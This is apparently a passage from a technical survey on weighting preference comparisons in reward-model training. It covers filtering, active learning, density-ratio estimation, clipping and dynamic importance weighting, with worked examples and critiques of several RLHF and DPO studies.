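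Lambert also describes a loss that treats the ranking as one outcome. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks the best of the K responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. This accounts for the correlations within a ranking. But ranking nine responses still involves eight choices, compared with three for ranking four responses, so longer rankings keep a larger weight unless the developer normalizes them.

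### Filtering by predicted reward difference

Filtering gives discarded comparisons a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 1. A filter that depends only on the prompt is a prompt weight, but most filters also depend on the responses. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) keep the comparisons in which an initial reward model gives the two responses very different rewards.

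Their argument concerns the gap between the loss on one recorded label and the expected loss over many annotators. Let Δ be the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser, and let ω be the probability that a person prefers the recorded winner. The expected loss exceeds the recorded loss by (1 − ω)Δ. Lin and colleagues average the square of this error over the data and write the result as

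$$\big[\mathrm{Var}(\omega)+(1-\mathbb{E}[\omega])^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

The bracket is small when ω is high and similar across comparisons. Since ω rises with the difference in reward, they conclude that comparisons with large, consistent reward differences make better training data.

This factorization treats ω and Δ as unrelated, but Lin and colleagues estimate ω as σ(Δ). Keeping large differences shrinks the bracketed factor but raises the other. By their figures for Llama-2-7B, the mean squared difference grew from 2.77 in the full data to 4.49 after filtering. Without the factorization, the error on one comparison is Δ(1 − σ(Δ)), which is zero for a tie, peaks at 0.28 when the difference is about 1.3, and then declines. The near-ties that the filter removes first therefore have the smallest error.

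The argument also assumes that ω is at least 0.5, meaning the recorded label is always the more likely one. With one annotator per comparison, that is often false. If 60% of people prefer response 1, the annotator will still choose response 2 40% of the time. With the correct reward difference of 0.405, the error is +0.162 when the label agrees with the majority and −0.243 when it doesn't. Weighted by frequency, these errors average to zero, so they are noise that shrinks as the dataset grows, rather than a bias, as Lin and colleagues call it. The error would be a bias if the labels were majority votes.

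The paper's own check gives another reason to doubt the assumption. GPT-4 judged 512 comparisons 12 times each. Among the fifth of comparisons with the smallest predicted differences, it agreed with the recorded labels less than half the time, compared with 83% among the fifth with the largest.

The experiments are more persuasive than the derivation. Lin and colleagues used HH-RLHF, which has separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained an initial reward model, ranked the training comparisons by the predicted difference in reward between the two responses, and kept the top share, which they varied from 40% to 90%. They trained a new reward model on each subset, used it for reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting responses with the preferred responses in the test data. They used random subsets of the same sizes as controls.

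| Language model | Win rate, all data | Win rate, best random subset | Win rate, best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Each win rate comes from 512 responses, so its standard error is about two percentage points. Picking the best subset size after seeing the results inflates the win rates for both filtered and random subsets, but the filter beat random selection at nearly every size. The filter also raised the win rate of a DPO model from 66.8% to 73.6%. Keeping less than about half the data generally hurt performance, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning an overly simple preference.

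If the model were well-specified and the labels followed it, discarding labelled comparisons could only add variance, so the gain must have another source. The filter may remove mislabelled comparisons, and it may also change the scale of the rewards. Reward models trained on filtered and random subsets had similar accuracy, but those trained on filtered subsets predicted larger reward differences. With the same penalty strength β, larger differences push the policy further from the reference model, much as a smaller β would. Comparing the policies at equal distances from the reference model would help to separate these explanations.

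The filter can also drastically change the mix of prompts. In the running example, an initial model with one parameter per type predicts differences of 1.39 on A and 0.85 on B. Keeping the half of the comparisons with the largest predicted differences would keep every A prompt and discard every B prompt. A shared parameter fitted to the remaining comparisons would be 1.39, but the best value for the target mix is −0.41. Lin and colleagues guard against one such shift by fixing the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness comparisons. Within each category, though, topics on which people agree still gain weight over topics on which they don't. A developer can extend this precaution by filtering each type of prompt separately.

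### Choosing comparisons for their information

A developer can also select comparisons before paying for labels, which is called active learning. For a linear reward, a comparison with feature difference z and predicted probability s contributes

$$s(1-s)\,zz^\top$$

to the Fisher information, the matrix whose inverse approximates the covariance of the fitted parameters. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the responses are equally likely to win and about 0.01 when one wins 99% of the time. It takes some 25 lopsided comparisons to match a single even one with the same features. Near-ties, which Lin and colleagues discard, are the most informative comparisons by this measure.

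The comparisons also have to provide information about every direction in which responses differ. D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximize the determinant of the total information matrix, which minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the parameters. Suppose 95% of the available pairs differ only in length and 5% differ only in humour, and all of them are near-ties. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would include about 50 that differ in humour. The determinant is proportional to the product of the two counts, so the D-optimal sample has 500 of each. Compared with random sampling, the variance of the humour coefficient falls tenfold and the variance of the length coefficient rises by a factor of 1.9. If the pairs that differ in humour all come from requests for jokes, those requests make up half the data instead of 5%.

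Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied this design to neural reward models by treating the last layer's inputs as fixed features. They compared eight selection methods on responses from three language models to the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. In each round, a method chose 125 to 1,000 comparisons from 20,000 candidates, an existing reward model labeled them, and the researchers retrained their model. Models trained on D-optimal selections ranked test responses most accurately and varied least between runs, whether or not the selection accounted for earlier labels. Choosing the comparisons with the largest predicted differences, the closest counterpart to Lin and colleagues' filter, did worse.

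The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Lin and colleagues filtered existing human labels, and many labels on near-ties may have been unreliable. Shen and colleagues used labels from a reward model, so the labels lacked the lapses and disagreements of human annotators. Their results support information-based selection when the labels are reliable.

Shen and colleagues also tried comparisons between responses to different prompts, which made every selection method more efficient. These comparisons provide information about how reward levels differ between prompts, which comparisons within a single prompt cannot determine.

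Which comparisons are informative depends on the goal. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want the model to order every pair correctly. They object that D-optimal design considers the width of the confidence interval for each reward difference but not its location. An interval from 1 to 3 already settles the order, but a narrower one from −0.2 to 0.4 does not, because it includes zero. Their method concentrates on the unsettled pairs and improved on existing methods in their experiments.

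But a mistake on a near-tie loses little reward, because the responses are almost equally good. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds the reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted model ranks highest. Its design selects all the comparisons before collecting any labels, and its worst-case guarantee is the best possible up to constant and logarithmic factors. Both analyses assume a well-specified linear model.

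Selecting responses can also call for an explicit prompt weight. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) draws some pairs from the current policy and others from two altered versions, one favouring responses with high implied rewards and the other favouring low ones. This makes pairs with a large predicted difference in reward more common. Because the sampling probabilities must sum to one on each prompt, they include a factor that varies between prompts. In the theoretical version, a prompt weight cancels this factor, so that the gradient of the preference loss approximately matches the gradient of the true objective for the policy. In experiments with labels from a reward model, the practical version reduced the annotation and computing needed for iterative DPO by over 40%.

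### When selection exposes errors in the labels

Changing the mix of prompts can stop labelling errors from cancelling out. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this for labels from language models in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. Suppose a judge chooses the longer response on 90% of A prompts and 20% of B prompts, while people choose it on 80% and 30%. With equal numbers of A and B prompts, both average 55%, and a shared parameter fitted to either set of labels is 0.20. If selection shifts the mix to 80% B, the parameter becomes −0.41 with people's labels and −0.66 with the judge's. Importance weights that produce the same mix create the same gap.

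Du and colleagues use some trusted human labels to fit the human reward and the judge's deviation from it together. Their design avoids comparisons on which the two are hard to tell apart and favours those that matter most for the policy. In tests on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges and 15 labelling budgets, its average regret was 29.1% lower than that of a matched design that did not account for having to estimate the judge's deviation. Regret here is the loss from using the policy implied by the fitted reward instead of the one implied by people's preferences. Du and colleagues also show that errors in how the deviation is described can reverse this advantage.

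### Weighting selected comparisons back

A developer who has selected comparisons at known probabilities can undo the effect of that selection by weighting each comparison by the inverse of its selection probability. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) uses these weights and controls their variance to limit the number of labels needed. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the selection probabilities are known exactly because the algorithm itself made the selection.

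If the model is well-specified, the developer should leave the selected data unweighted. Selection by prompt and response features doesn't change how people choose between the responses, so weights would only add variance. For example, if selection turns equal numbers of A and B prompts into 90% A and 10% B, restoring the original mix requires weights of 0.56 for A and 5 for B, which reduce 1,000 comparisons to an effective sample size of 360.

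This assumes that selection doesn't depend on the comparison's own label. If a developer discards comparisons whose labels disagree with an initial model, a 60% preference can become 100%, and even a well-specified model will learn the wrong reward. A filter that uses a model trained on the same labels, as Lin and colleagues' does, carries some of this risk because the model may have partly memorized them.

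If the model is misspecified, the mix of selected prompts changes what it learns. With 90% A prompts, the shared parameter approaches 1.10. Weighting back to the original mix returns it to 0.20, but the developer wants −0.41, so it is better to weight directly to the target. That leaves an effective sample of only about 155, as calculated earlier for a 90:10 mix. Selecting prompts with the target in mind would have avoided most of this reduction in sample size.

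Picking the top-scoring comparisons outright makes an exact correction impossible, because the others had no chance of selection. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, suggest randomizing, for example by choosing uniformly some of the time. They also show that simple inverse probabilities are wrong when selection draws from a finite pool without replacement, since each draw changes what remains. If the pool has N items, the developer labels M of them, and the m-th choice had probability g_m at that step, their corrected weight is

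$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,g_m}-1\right).$$

With a pool of 10,000 comparisons and a budget of 1,000 labels, the first comparison chosen gets a weight of 0.19 if it was ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform selection, and 1.9 if it was half as likely. Simply dividing 1 by the relative likelihood would give 0.1 and 2. All the weights equal 1 when selection is uniform or when the developer labels the whole pool.

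Farquhar and colleagues' experiments only partly match the division between well-specified and misspecified models. When they fitted a straight line to curved data, the weights improved the fit, as expected. But when they trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to classify images, the weights removed the bias in the measured loss but did not improve the trained model, and often made it slightly worse.

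They attribute this to overfitting, which makes the training loss too low, while actively selecting hard examples makes it too high. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one can hurt. *Active Learning to Overcome Sample Selection Bias* (2011), a study of classifying variable stars, likewise found that importance weighting barely changed a flexible classifier's performance.

Neither study trained reward models, so a developer should compare both fits on held-out comparisons from the target mix. If those comparisons were also actively selected, weights are useful there even when they don't help in training. Calculating the weights directly requires a record of the selection probabilities. Without one, the developer has to estimate the weights from the data or learn them using a validation set.

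## Estimating the weights and limiting extreme ones

A developer who wants to weight prompts by q(x)/p(x) rarely knows either distribution. They usually have the prompts in their comparisons and a sample of prompts from the intended use, such as a log of users' requests. Several methods can estimate the weights from these two samples, but most also need a way to limit the largest weights, which tend to be the least reliable.

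### Ratios of topic shares

The simplest method is to sort the training and target prompts into topics, then divide each topic's share of the target sample by its share of the training sample. Suppose the training prompts are half type A and half type B, and a random sample of 500 target prompts contains 100 of type A and 400 of type B. The estimated weights are then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for A and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for B, as in the running example.

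The target sample also adds error. With 500 target prompts, the estimated share of A has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which causes an error of about 0.037 in the shared parameter θ. With 1,000 comparisons, this is smaller than the standard error of 0.073 from the comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, that standard error falls to 0.007, and the target sample becomes the main source of error. More target prompts are easy to collect, since they need no responses or labels.

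Weighting by topic share corrects the mix of topics but not the mix of prompts within each topic. If explanations count as one topic, and users mostly want medical explanations while the training explanations are mostly about history, a single weight leaves medicine as rare among explanations as before. Narrower topics help, but their shares are estimated from smaller counts. A topic with 4 of 10,000 training prompts and 10 of 500 target prompts gets a weight of 50, but the true ratio could easily be half or twice that.

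### A classifier between training and target prompts

A classifier can estimate the ratio without a fixed list of topics. The developer pools n_p training prompts with n_q target prompts and trains the classifier to predict which sample each prompt came from. Let g(x) be the probability that prompt x came from the target sample. By Bayes' rule,

$$g(x)=\frac{n_q\,q(x)}{n_q\,q(x)+n_p\,p(x)},\qquad \frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}=\frac{n_q}{n_p}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{n_p}{n_q}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}.$$

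The weight is the classifier's odds, corrected for the sizes of the two samples. *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) derives the weight this way and suggests logistic regression, random forests or neural networks as the classifier.

Suppose the running example has 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 target prompts. The pool then contains 5,000 training prompts and 200 target prompts of type A, so g is 0.038 on A, the odds are 0.04, and the weight is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. On B, the counts are 5,000 and 800, so the odds are 0.16 and the weight is 1.6. Omitting the factor of 10 gives weights of 0.04 and 0.16, which have the right ratio but are ten times too small.

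A large classifier may memorize which prompts were in the training sample. It then gives nearly all of them a probability close to zero, and the differences between their weights are mostly noise. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) avoids this by dividing the data into folds and estimating the weights in each fold with a classifier trained on the others.

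The formula also needs accurate probabilities, which a classifier may not produce even if it ranks prompts well. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that these ratios are sensitive to calibration and can vary widely when the two samples barely overlap. With samples of equal size, increasing g from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the weight from 1 to 1.04, but increasing it from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) shows this instability in an example with only one variable, where the classifier's estimates followed the general trend of the ratios but had high variance.

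The classifier works from some description z of the prompt, such as a vector from a language model. The ratio it estimates is

$$\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[w(x)\mid z\big],$$

the average of the exact weight over training prompts with the same description. Topic shares are the special case in which z is just the topic. A description that leaves out an important difference leaves that part of the shift uncorrected.

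Too much detail in the classifier's inputs can also do harm. Suppose the target prompts are more recent than the training prompts and often mention a new phone. A good classifier will use the phone to separate the samples, so the few training prompts that mention it will get very large weights, even if the phone doesn't affect which responses people prefer. These weights may be correct density ratios, but they increase the variance without removing any bias. The classifier that best separates the samples therefore may not give the best weights.

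*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that logistic regression, a simple classifier, gives the correct ratio when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as two normal distributions with equal covariances. The paper still recommends truncating the estimated ratios before using them as weights.

### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching skips the probabilities and looks for weights that make the training sample resemble the target sample. Let φ(z) be a vector of features, z_i the descriptions of the n training prompts, and z′_j those of the m target prompts. The method minimizes the squared distance between the two samples' average features:

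$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\varphi(z_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\varphi(z'_j)\Big\|^2 .$$

If φ records only the type, as (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, the weighted training average is (0.5w_A, 0.5w_B). The target average is (0.2, 0.8), so the best weights are again w_A = 0.4 and w_B = 1.6. If φ records only the number of words, all weights that reproduce the target's average length match the target equally well, including many that give the wrong proportions of A and B.

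A kernel k(z, z′), which measures the similarity of two prompts, lets the developer match a very large set of features without listing them. Multiplied by n² and without its constant term, the objective becomes

$$\sum_{i,l}w_i w_l\,k(z_i,z_l)-\frac{2n}{m}\sum_{i,j}w_i\,k(z_i,z'_j).$$

The first sum penalizes putting a lot of weight on training prompts that resemble one another, and the second rewards putting weight on training prompts that resemble target prompts. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) also requires each weight to lie between 0 and a cap B, and the mean weight to be close to 1.

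For 100,000 training prompts, the first sum has ten billion terms, so Fang and colleagues solve the problem separately in each training batch. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation this requires as substantial and proposes a faster version. Other estimators fit the ratio as a function of z. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* lists two: KLIEP, which minimizes a KL divergence, and LSIF, which minimizes a squared error.

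All of these methods depend on good features, and for complex data the best features come from a trained model. Fang and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because the weights are estimated using a model that must itself be trained with the weights. When they took features from a classifier trained without weights, the result was only slightly better than without such features. Their solution, dynamic importance weighting, updates the weights in every batch using the current model.

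In one version, the weights make the model's losses in the training batch follow the same distribution as its losses in a batch of labelled target examples. This is easier than matching the inputs, but the loss depends on the label, so these are no longer prompt weights. In the one-parameter model of the running example, the loss depends only on whether the annotator chose the longer response. Annotators chose it in 55% of training comparisons and 40% of target comparisons, so training comparisons where the longer response won get a weight of 0.73 and the others get 1.33, whatever their type.

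These weights lead to the right shared parameter, −0.41. But if they stayed fixed, they would be wrong for a model with one parameter per type, because they would move the best prediction on A from 80% to 69%. Re-estimating the weights can correct this. As the two parameters separate, the losses on A and B start to differ, and when the model predicts the true preferences, exact matching gives weights of 0.4 and 1.6 again.

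### Flattening, relative weights and clipping

The density ratio can be unbounded, even between two normal distributions. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that this makes the ratio hard to estimate and gives the weighted fit a high variance. Three common remedies replace w with a less extreme function of w:

$$\text{flattening: } w^{\eta},\qquad \text{relative weight: } \frac{w}{\alpha w+1-\alpha}=\frac{q}{\alpha q+(1-\alpha)p},\qquad \text{clipping: } \min(w,c).$$

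Flattening raises the ratio q/p to a power η between 0 and 1, which gives equal weights at η = 0 and the full ratio at η = 1. The weighted loss then represents a prompt mix proportional to p^(1−η)q^η. Flattening shrinks weights above 1, but they can still be unbounded. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues, 2011) introduced relative weights, which never exceed 1/α. Clipping at c changes only the weights above c.

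The table shows the results of the three methods on the dataset with 90% A and 10% B, with the usual target of 20% A and 80% B. The last column is the effective sample size for 1,000 comparisons.

| Weights | Weight on A | Weight on B | Mix the loss stands for (A:B) | Fitted θ | Effective comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 90:10 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 0.47 | 2.83 | 60:40 | 0.41 | 500 |
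| Clipped, c = 4 | 0.22 | 4 | 33:67 | −0.13 | 219 |
| Relative, α = 0.1 | 0.24 | 4.71 | 32:68 | −0.17 | 208 |
| Full ratio | 0.22 | 8 | 20:80 | −0.41 | 155 |

All three move the fitted parameter back towards the unweighted value, and this bias does not shrink with more data. With 1,000 comparisons, clipping at 4 reduces the standard error from 0.157 to 0.133 but adds a bias of 0.27. Clipping gives a smaller expected squared error than the full ratio only below about 100 comparisons. If annotators chose the longer response 56% of the time on A and 54% on B, the bias would be 0.011, and clipping would be better up to about 65,000 comparisons. The right limit depends on both the size of the weights and how much preferences differ between heavily and lightly weighted prompts.

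Yamada and colleagues estimate the relative weight directly by least squares, which only requires solving a system of linear equations. They show that the error in estimating the divergence between two distributions depends on the largest ratio, so the bound of 1/α also helps with estimation. A classifier can also provide relative weights with almost no extra work. With α = n_q/(n_q + n_p), the relative weight is g(x)/α, so the developer can use the classifier's probability g(x) and avoid dividing by 1 − g(x), which is unstable when g(x) is near 1.

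### Self-normalization

Self-normalization divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

$$\hat L_{\mathrm{SN}}(r)=\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell_i(r)}{\sum_i w(x_i)},$$

where ℓ_i is the loss on comparison i. It doesn't stop one weight from dominating. On a full dataset it only rescales the loss, so it is mainly useful for measuring a loss.

The estimate is biased because its denominator is random. When the exact weights have mean 1, the bias is approximately −E_p[w²(ℓ − L_q)]/n, where L_q is the loss on the target mix. For the reward model with θ = 1 and equal numbers of A and B prompts, this is −0.0001 at 1,000 comparisons. In return, the standard error of the measured loss falls from 0.028 to 0.018, because a dataset with too many B prompts no longer raises the total weight. The bias grows as n shrinks, which adds to the risk of rescaling weights within small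 batches.

### Weights re-estimated during DPO training

Experiments on language models provide little evidence about the effect of estimated prompt weights alone, because in the main experiments the weights also depend on the responses, the labels or the source of the data. Other parts of training often change too.

The experiments in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift* come closest to the problem of weighting prompts. Lodkaew and colleagues apply dynamic importance weighting to DPO, using a large training set and a much smaller set of labelled comparisons from the target distribution. At each update, they take a batch from each set and use the current policy to compute either the DPO loss of each comparison or the implied rewards of its two responses. They then estimate the density ratio between the two batches from these values and use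 it to weight the DPO losses of the training batch.

They tested three shifts. In each, the training data mixed relevant comparisons with irrelevant ones:

| Scenario | Training data | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless responses | Helpful responses, some of them harmful | Helpful, harmless responses |
| Cultural preferences | Labels reflecting American and Indian culture | Labels reflecting Indian culture |
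| Science | Prompts about science fiction and science | Science |

Overall, weighting improved the win rate by about 4% compared with ordinary DPO. The gains were larger for harmless responses and science than for cultural preferences, and performance fell as the shift became more severe. The choice of density-ratio estimator made no significant difference.

Prompts shift in the science scenario, so the gain there is encouraging for prompt weighting. But the data comes from SHP, the collection of preferences between Reddit replies. People who discuss science may write and prefer different replies from people who discuss science fiction. The weights can also reflect these differences, because they are computed from losses or rewards and can differ between two comparisons on the same prompt. A cleaner test would estimate weights from the prompts alone and compare them with equal weights. It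 would also include a model trained only on the science comparisons, since a developer who can recognize the irrelevant prompts could drop them.

### Reweighting the reward model as the policy changes

Ackermann and colleagues correct for a change in responses. The first reward model learns from pairs written by the initial language model, π₁. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards responses that π₁ would seldom write, where a misspecified reward model may be inaccurate. After each stage of training, they refit the reward model to the original comparisons with the weight

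$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)},$$

where π_i is the current policy. This is the response-pair factor on its own. The method needs no new labels and no density-ratio estimator, because both models can compute the probabilities of the responses. It does require access to π₁, which rules out comparisons written by unknown models.

After refitting the reward model, they reset the reinforcement learning optimizer and the network that predicts future reward. They also change the reference model in the KL penalty from π₁ to the policy at the end of the previous stage.

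They prove a bound for the weighted fit θ̃. If no weight exceeds W and no loss exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L_{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta)-L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)\le 4W\,\mathcal R_n+WC\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

L_{π_i} is the expected loss on pairs from the current policy, and θ* minimizes that loss. R_n, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the reward models in the class can fit random labels. The bound is proportional to the largest weight, W. With the 278,496 comparisons used in the experiments, the last term alone exceeds C, the largest possible loss, once W passes about 200.

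Like the earlier bound based on C∞, this one can be far above the actual error when few comparisons have large weights. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds a related error, the error in the policy's expected reward, by the root-mean-square weight times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. In the earlier example, where the largest weight is 100, the root-mean-square weight is only 1.4.

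The main experiments used another reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, instead of human annotators to label the comparisons and to measure how often the final policy's responses beat the reference responses in the dataset. The baseline was PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, or GRPO for the largest model.

| Task | Model | PPO or GRPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
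| Summarizing Reddit posts | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Answering short requests | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Answering short requests | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

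The first row averages three random seeds, and the others are single runs. The gain was similar when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judgments, with the win rate rising from 57.0% to 70.4% over three stages. The full procedure clearly improves on the baseline, especially in summarization, but the weights may contribute little to that improvement.

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the raw weights can be enormous. If the policy makes each of 106 tokens 24% more likely, the whole response becomes about 10¹⁰ times as likely. Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to the power η = 0.001, which turns 10¹⁰ into 1.02 and 10⁻¹⁰ into 0.98. The main language-model experiments also use relative weights with a maximum of 10, which flattening reduces to 1.002. The refitted reward model therefore minimizes almost the same loss as the original. Ackermann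 and colleagues describe this exponent as roughly a geometric mean over the tokens of a response, but for 106 tokens a geometric mean would need an exponent of 0.0094, about nine times as large.

Their ablations, which add parts of the method to PPO one at a time, suggest the same conclusion. All use Pythia 1B on summarization with one seed.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
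| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing only the KL reference, with the original reward model and no weights, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained over three stages. The full method adds 1.1 points to this change alone with two stages and 4.2 with three. In the main results for this model and task, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.7 to 2.9 points, so a single run of each method isn't enough to establish differences of this size. Weakening the KL penalty in PPO also helped, but less than the full method.

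Even the extra 4.2 points may not come from the weights. The full method trains a new reward model at each stage, and a new model may not make the same errors that the policy has learned to exploit. The ablations don't include retraining with all the weights equal to 1, which would separate the effect of retraining from that of the weights.

Ackermann and colleagues varied the exponent, using two stages and one seed. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. An exponent of 0.03 turns a ratio of 10¹⁰ into a weight of 2, so the weights are no longer negligible, but the win rate was no higher than at 0.001.

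Their toy experiment gives better evidence that the weights themselves help. The policy chooses a point in a two-dimensional square, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units, too small to represent the whole reward function. With unflattened weights, the refitted reward model became more accurate near the current policy, and training came close to the best policy in three stages while ordinary PPO stagnated. Theory predicts a benefit from weights when the reward model is limited in this way, but the task is far simpler than scoring text.

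Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, 2025) weight the DPO loss by the same response ratio, but clip it instead of flattening it. They report less overoptimization than with ordinary DPO, particularly when regularization is weak. Their text describes the threshold as a maximum weight, which requires taking the smaller of the weight and the threshold, but their printed formula takes the larger. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) also reweights preference data to account for a shift in the responses to each prompt. Neither method's weights correct the mix of prompts.

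### Learning weights from validation loss

A developer can also choose weights for their effect on the trained model, without estimating a density ratio. Wang and colleagues weight individual comparisons this way. They estimate how small changes in the weights would affect the reward model's behaviour, solve for weights that should make it worse on an easy test set, where superficial cues help, and better on a hard one, and then retrain on the reweighted data. The calculation is a first-order approximation, so it is most reliable for small changes.

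Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, instead minimize the loss on a validation set:

$$\min_{w}\;L_{\mathrm{val}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big)+\lambda\sum_i\big(w_i-w_i^0\big)^2,\qquad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i w_i\,L_i(\theta).$$

Solving the problem on the right trains the reward model with given weights, and solving the one on the left adjusts the weights so that the trained model does better on validation data. The penalty keeps the weights near their initial values w⁰ = exp(u − γd), where u is the variance of the model's predictions when random parts of the network are switched off, d is the disagreement between the prediction and the label, and γ sets how much d counts relative to u. An example starts with a high weight if the model's prediction is uncertain but does not strongly contradict the label.

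Solving for the weights exactly would mean retraining the reward model for every candidate set. DORM instead updates the weights, the model and an auxiliary copy of the model together, which raises the training time per pass through the data from 2.4 to 3.5 hours.

With 50,000 training examples and 3,500 validation examples, a reward model with 12 billion parameters averaged 85.3% on RewardBench without weights. The initial weights alone raised this to 86.4%, validation-based weights alone to 89.1%, and the two together to 90.2%. The models without validation-based weights also trained on the validation examples, so extra data does not explain the gain. With 10,000 validation examples, the full method reached 91.5%.

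These results do not directly apply to the Bradley-Terry loss, because DORM's reward model fits ratings. It predicts twelve attributes of each response by minimizing squared error, and Zhang and colleagues convert preferences into ratings of 4 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. Squared error penalizes scoring both responses to a prompt too high or too low by the same amount. The Bradley-Terry loss ignores such errors, so the best weights may differ.

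In practice, DORM also sets just one weight for each of its five source datasets. This resembles setting one weight per topic, but the sources differ in their responses, annotators and label quality as well as their prompts. The learned weights seem to reflect these other differences more than the mix of prompts. The training set had 20,000 examples from HelpSteer2 and 5,000 from OpenAssistant2, while the validation set had equal numbers from each source. Density ratios would therefore give an OpenAssistant2 example four times the weight of a HelpSteer2 example. DORM instead gave OpenAssistant2 examples an average weight of 0.07 and HelpSteer2 examples 0.32. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisier or less reliable data in OpenAssistant2.

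## Whether weights still act in large neural networks

DORM's results suggest that weights can change what a network with 12 billion parameters learns. In earlier experiments on smaller networks, the effect of weights wore off when training continued long enough.

### Weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each. They multiplied the loss on one class by a weight as low as 1/256 and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early in training, the networks assigned more test images to the class with the larger weight. This effect then shrank, and by the end the share of test images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

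Networks trained with different weights also mostly agreed on individual images. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings led to the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some noise, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the model's predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

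An L2 penalty (proportional to the squared size of the parameters) preserved part of the weights' effect, but dropout (switching off random units during training) did not. A residual network with batch normalization, which rescales internal values within each batch, still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs. The response vanished without batch normalization, and Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

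These weights depended on the label, cat or dog. Comparisons have no such classes, because swapping the two responses reverses the label. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, replicated the fading on a smaller scale and then tested weights closer to prompt weights. The task was to tell animals from vehicles, and the weights corrected the ratio of cats to dogs among the animals, or of cars to trucks among the vehicles. Validation accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, so this test can't show whether the weights had an effect.

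### Why the weights drop out

The margin, m, is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A dataset is separable if some setting of the parameters makes every margin positive. With a linear reward, doubling those parameters doubles every margin, so the loss approaches zero as the parameters grow, for any positive prompt weights. No finite parameters minimize the loss, and the ranking of new responses depends on the direction in which the parameters grow.

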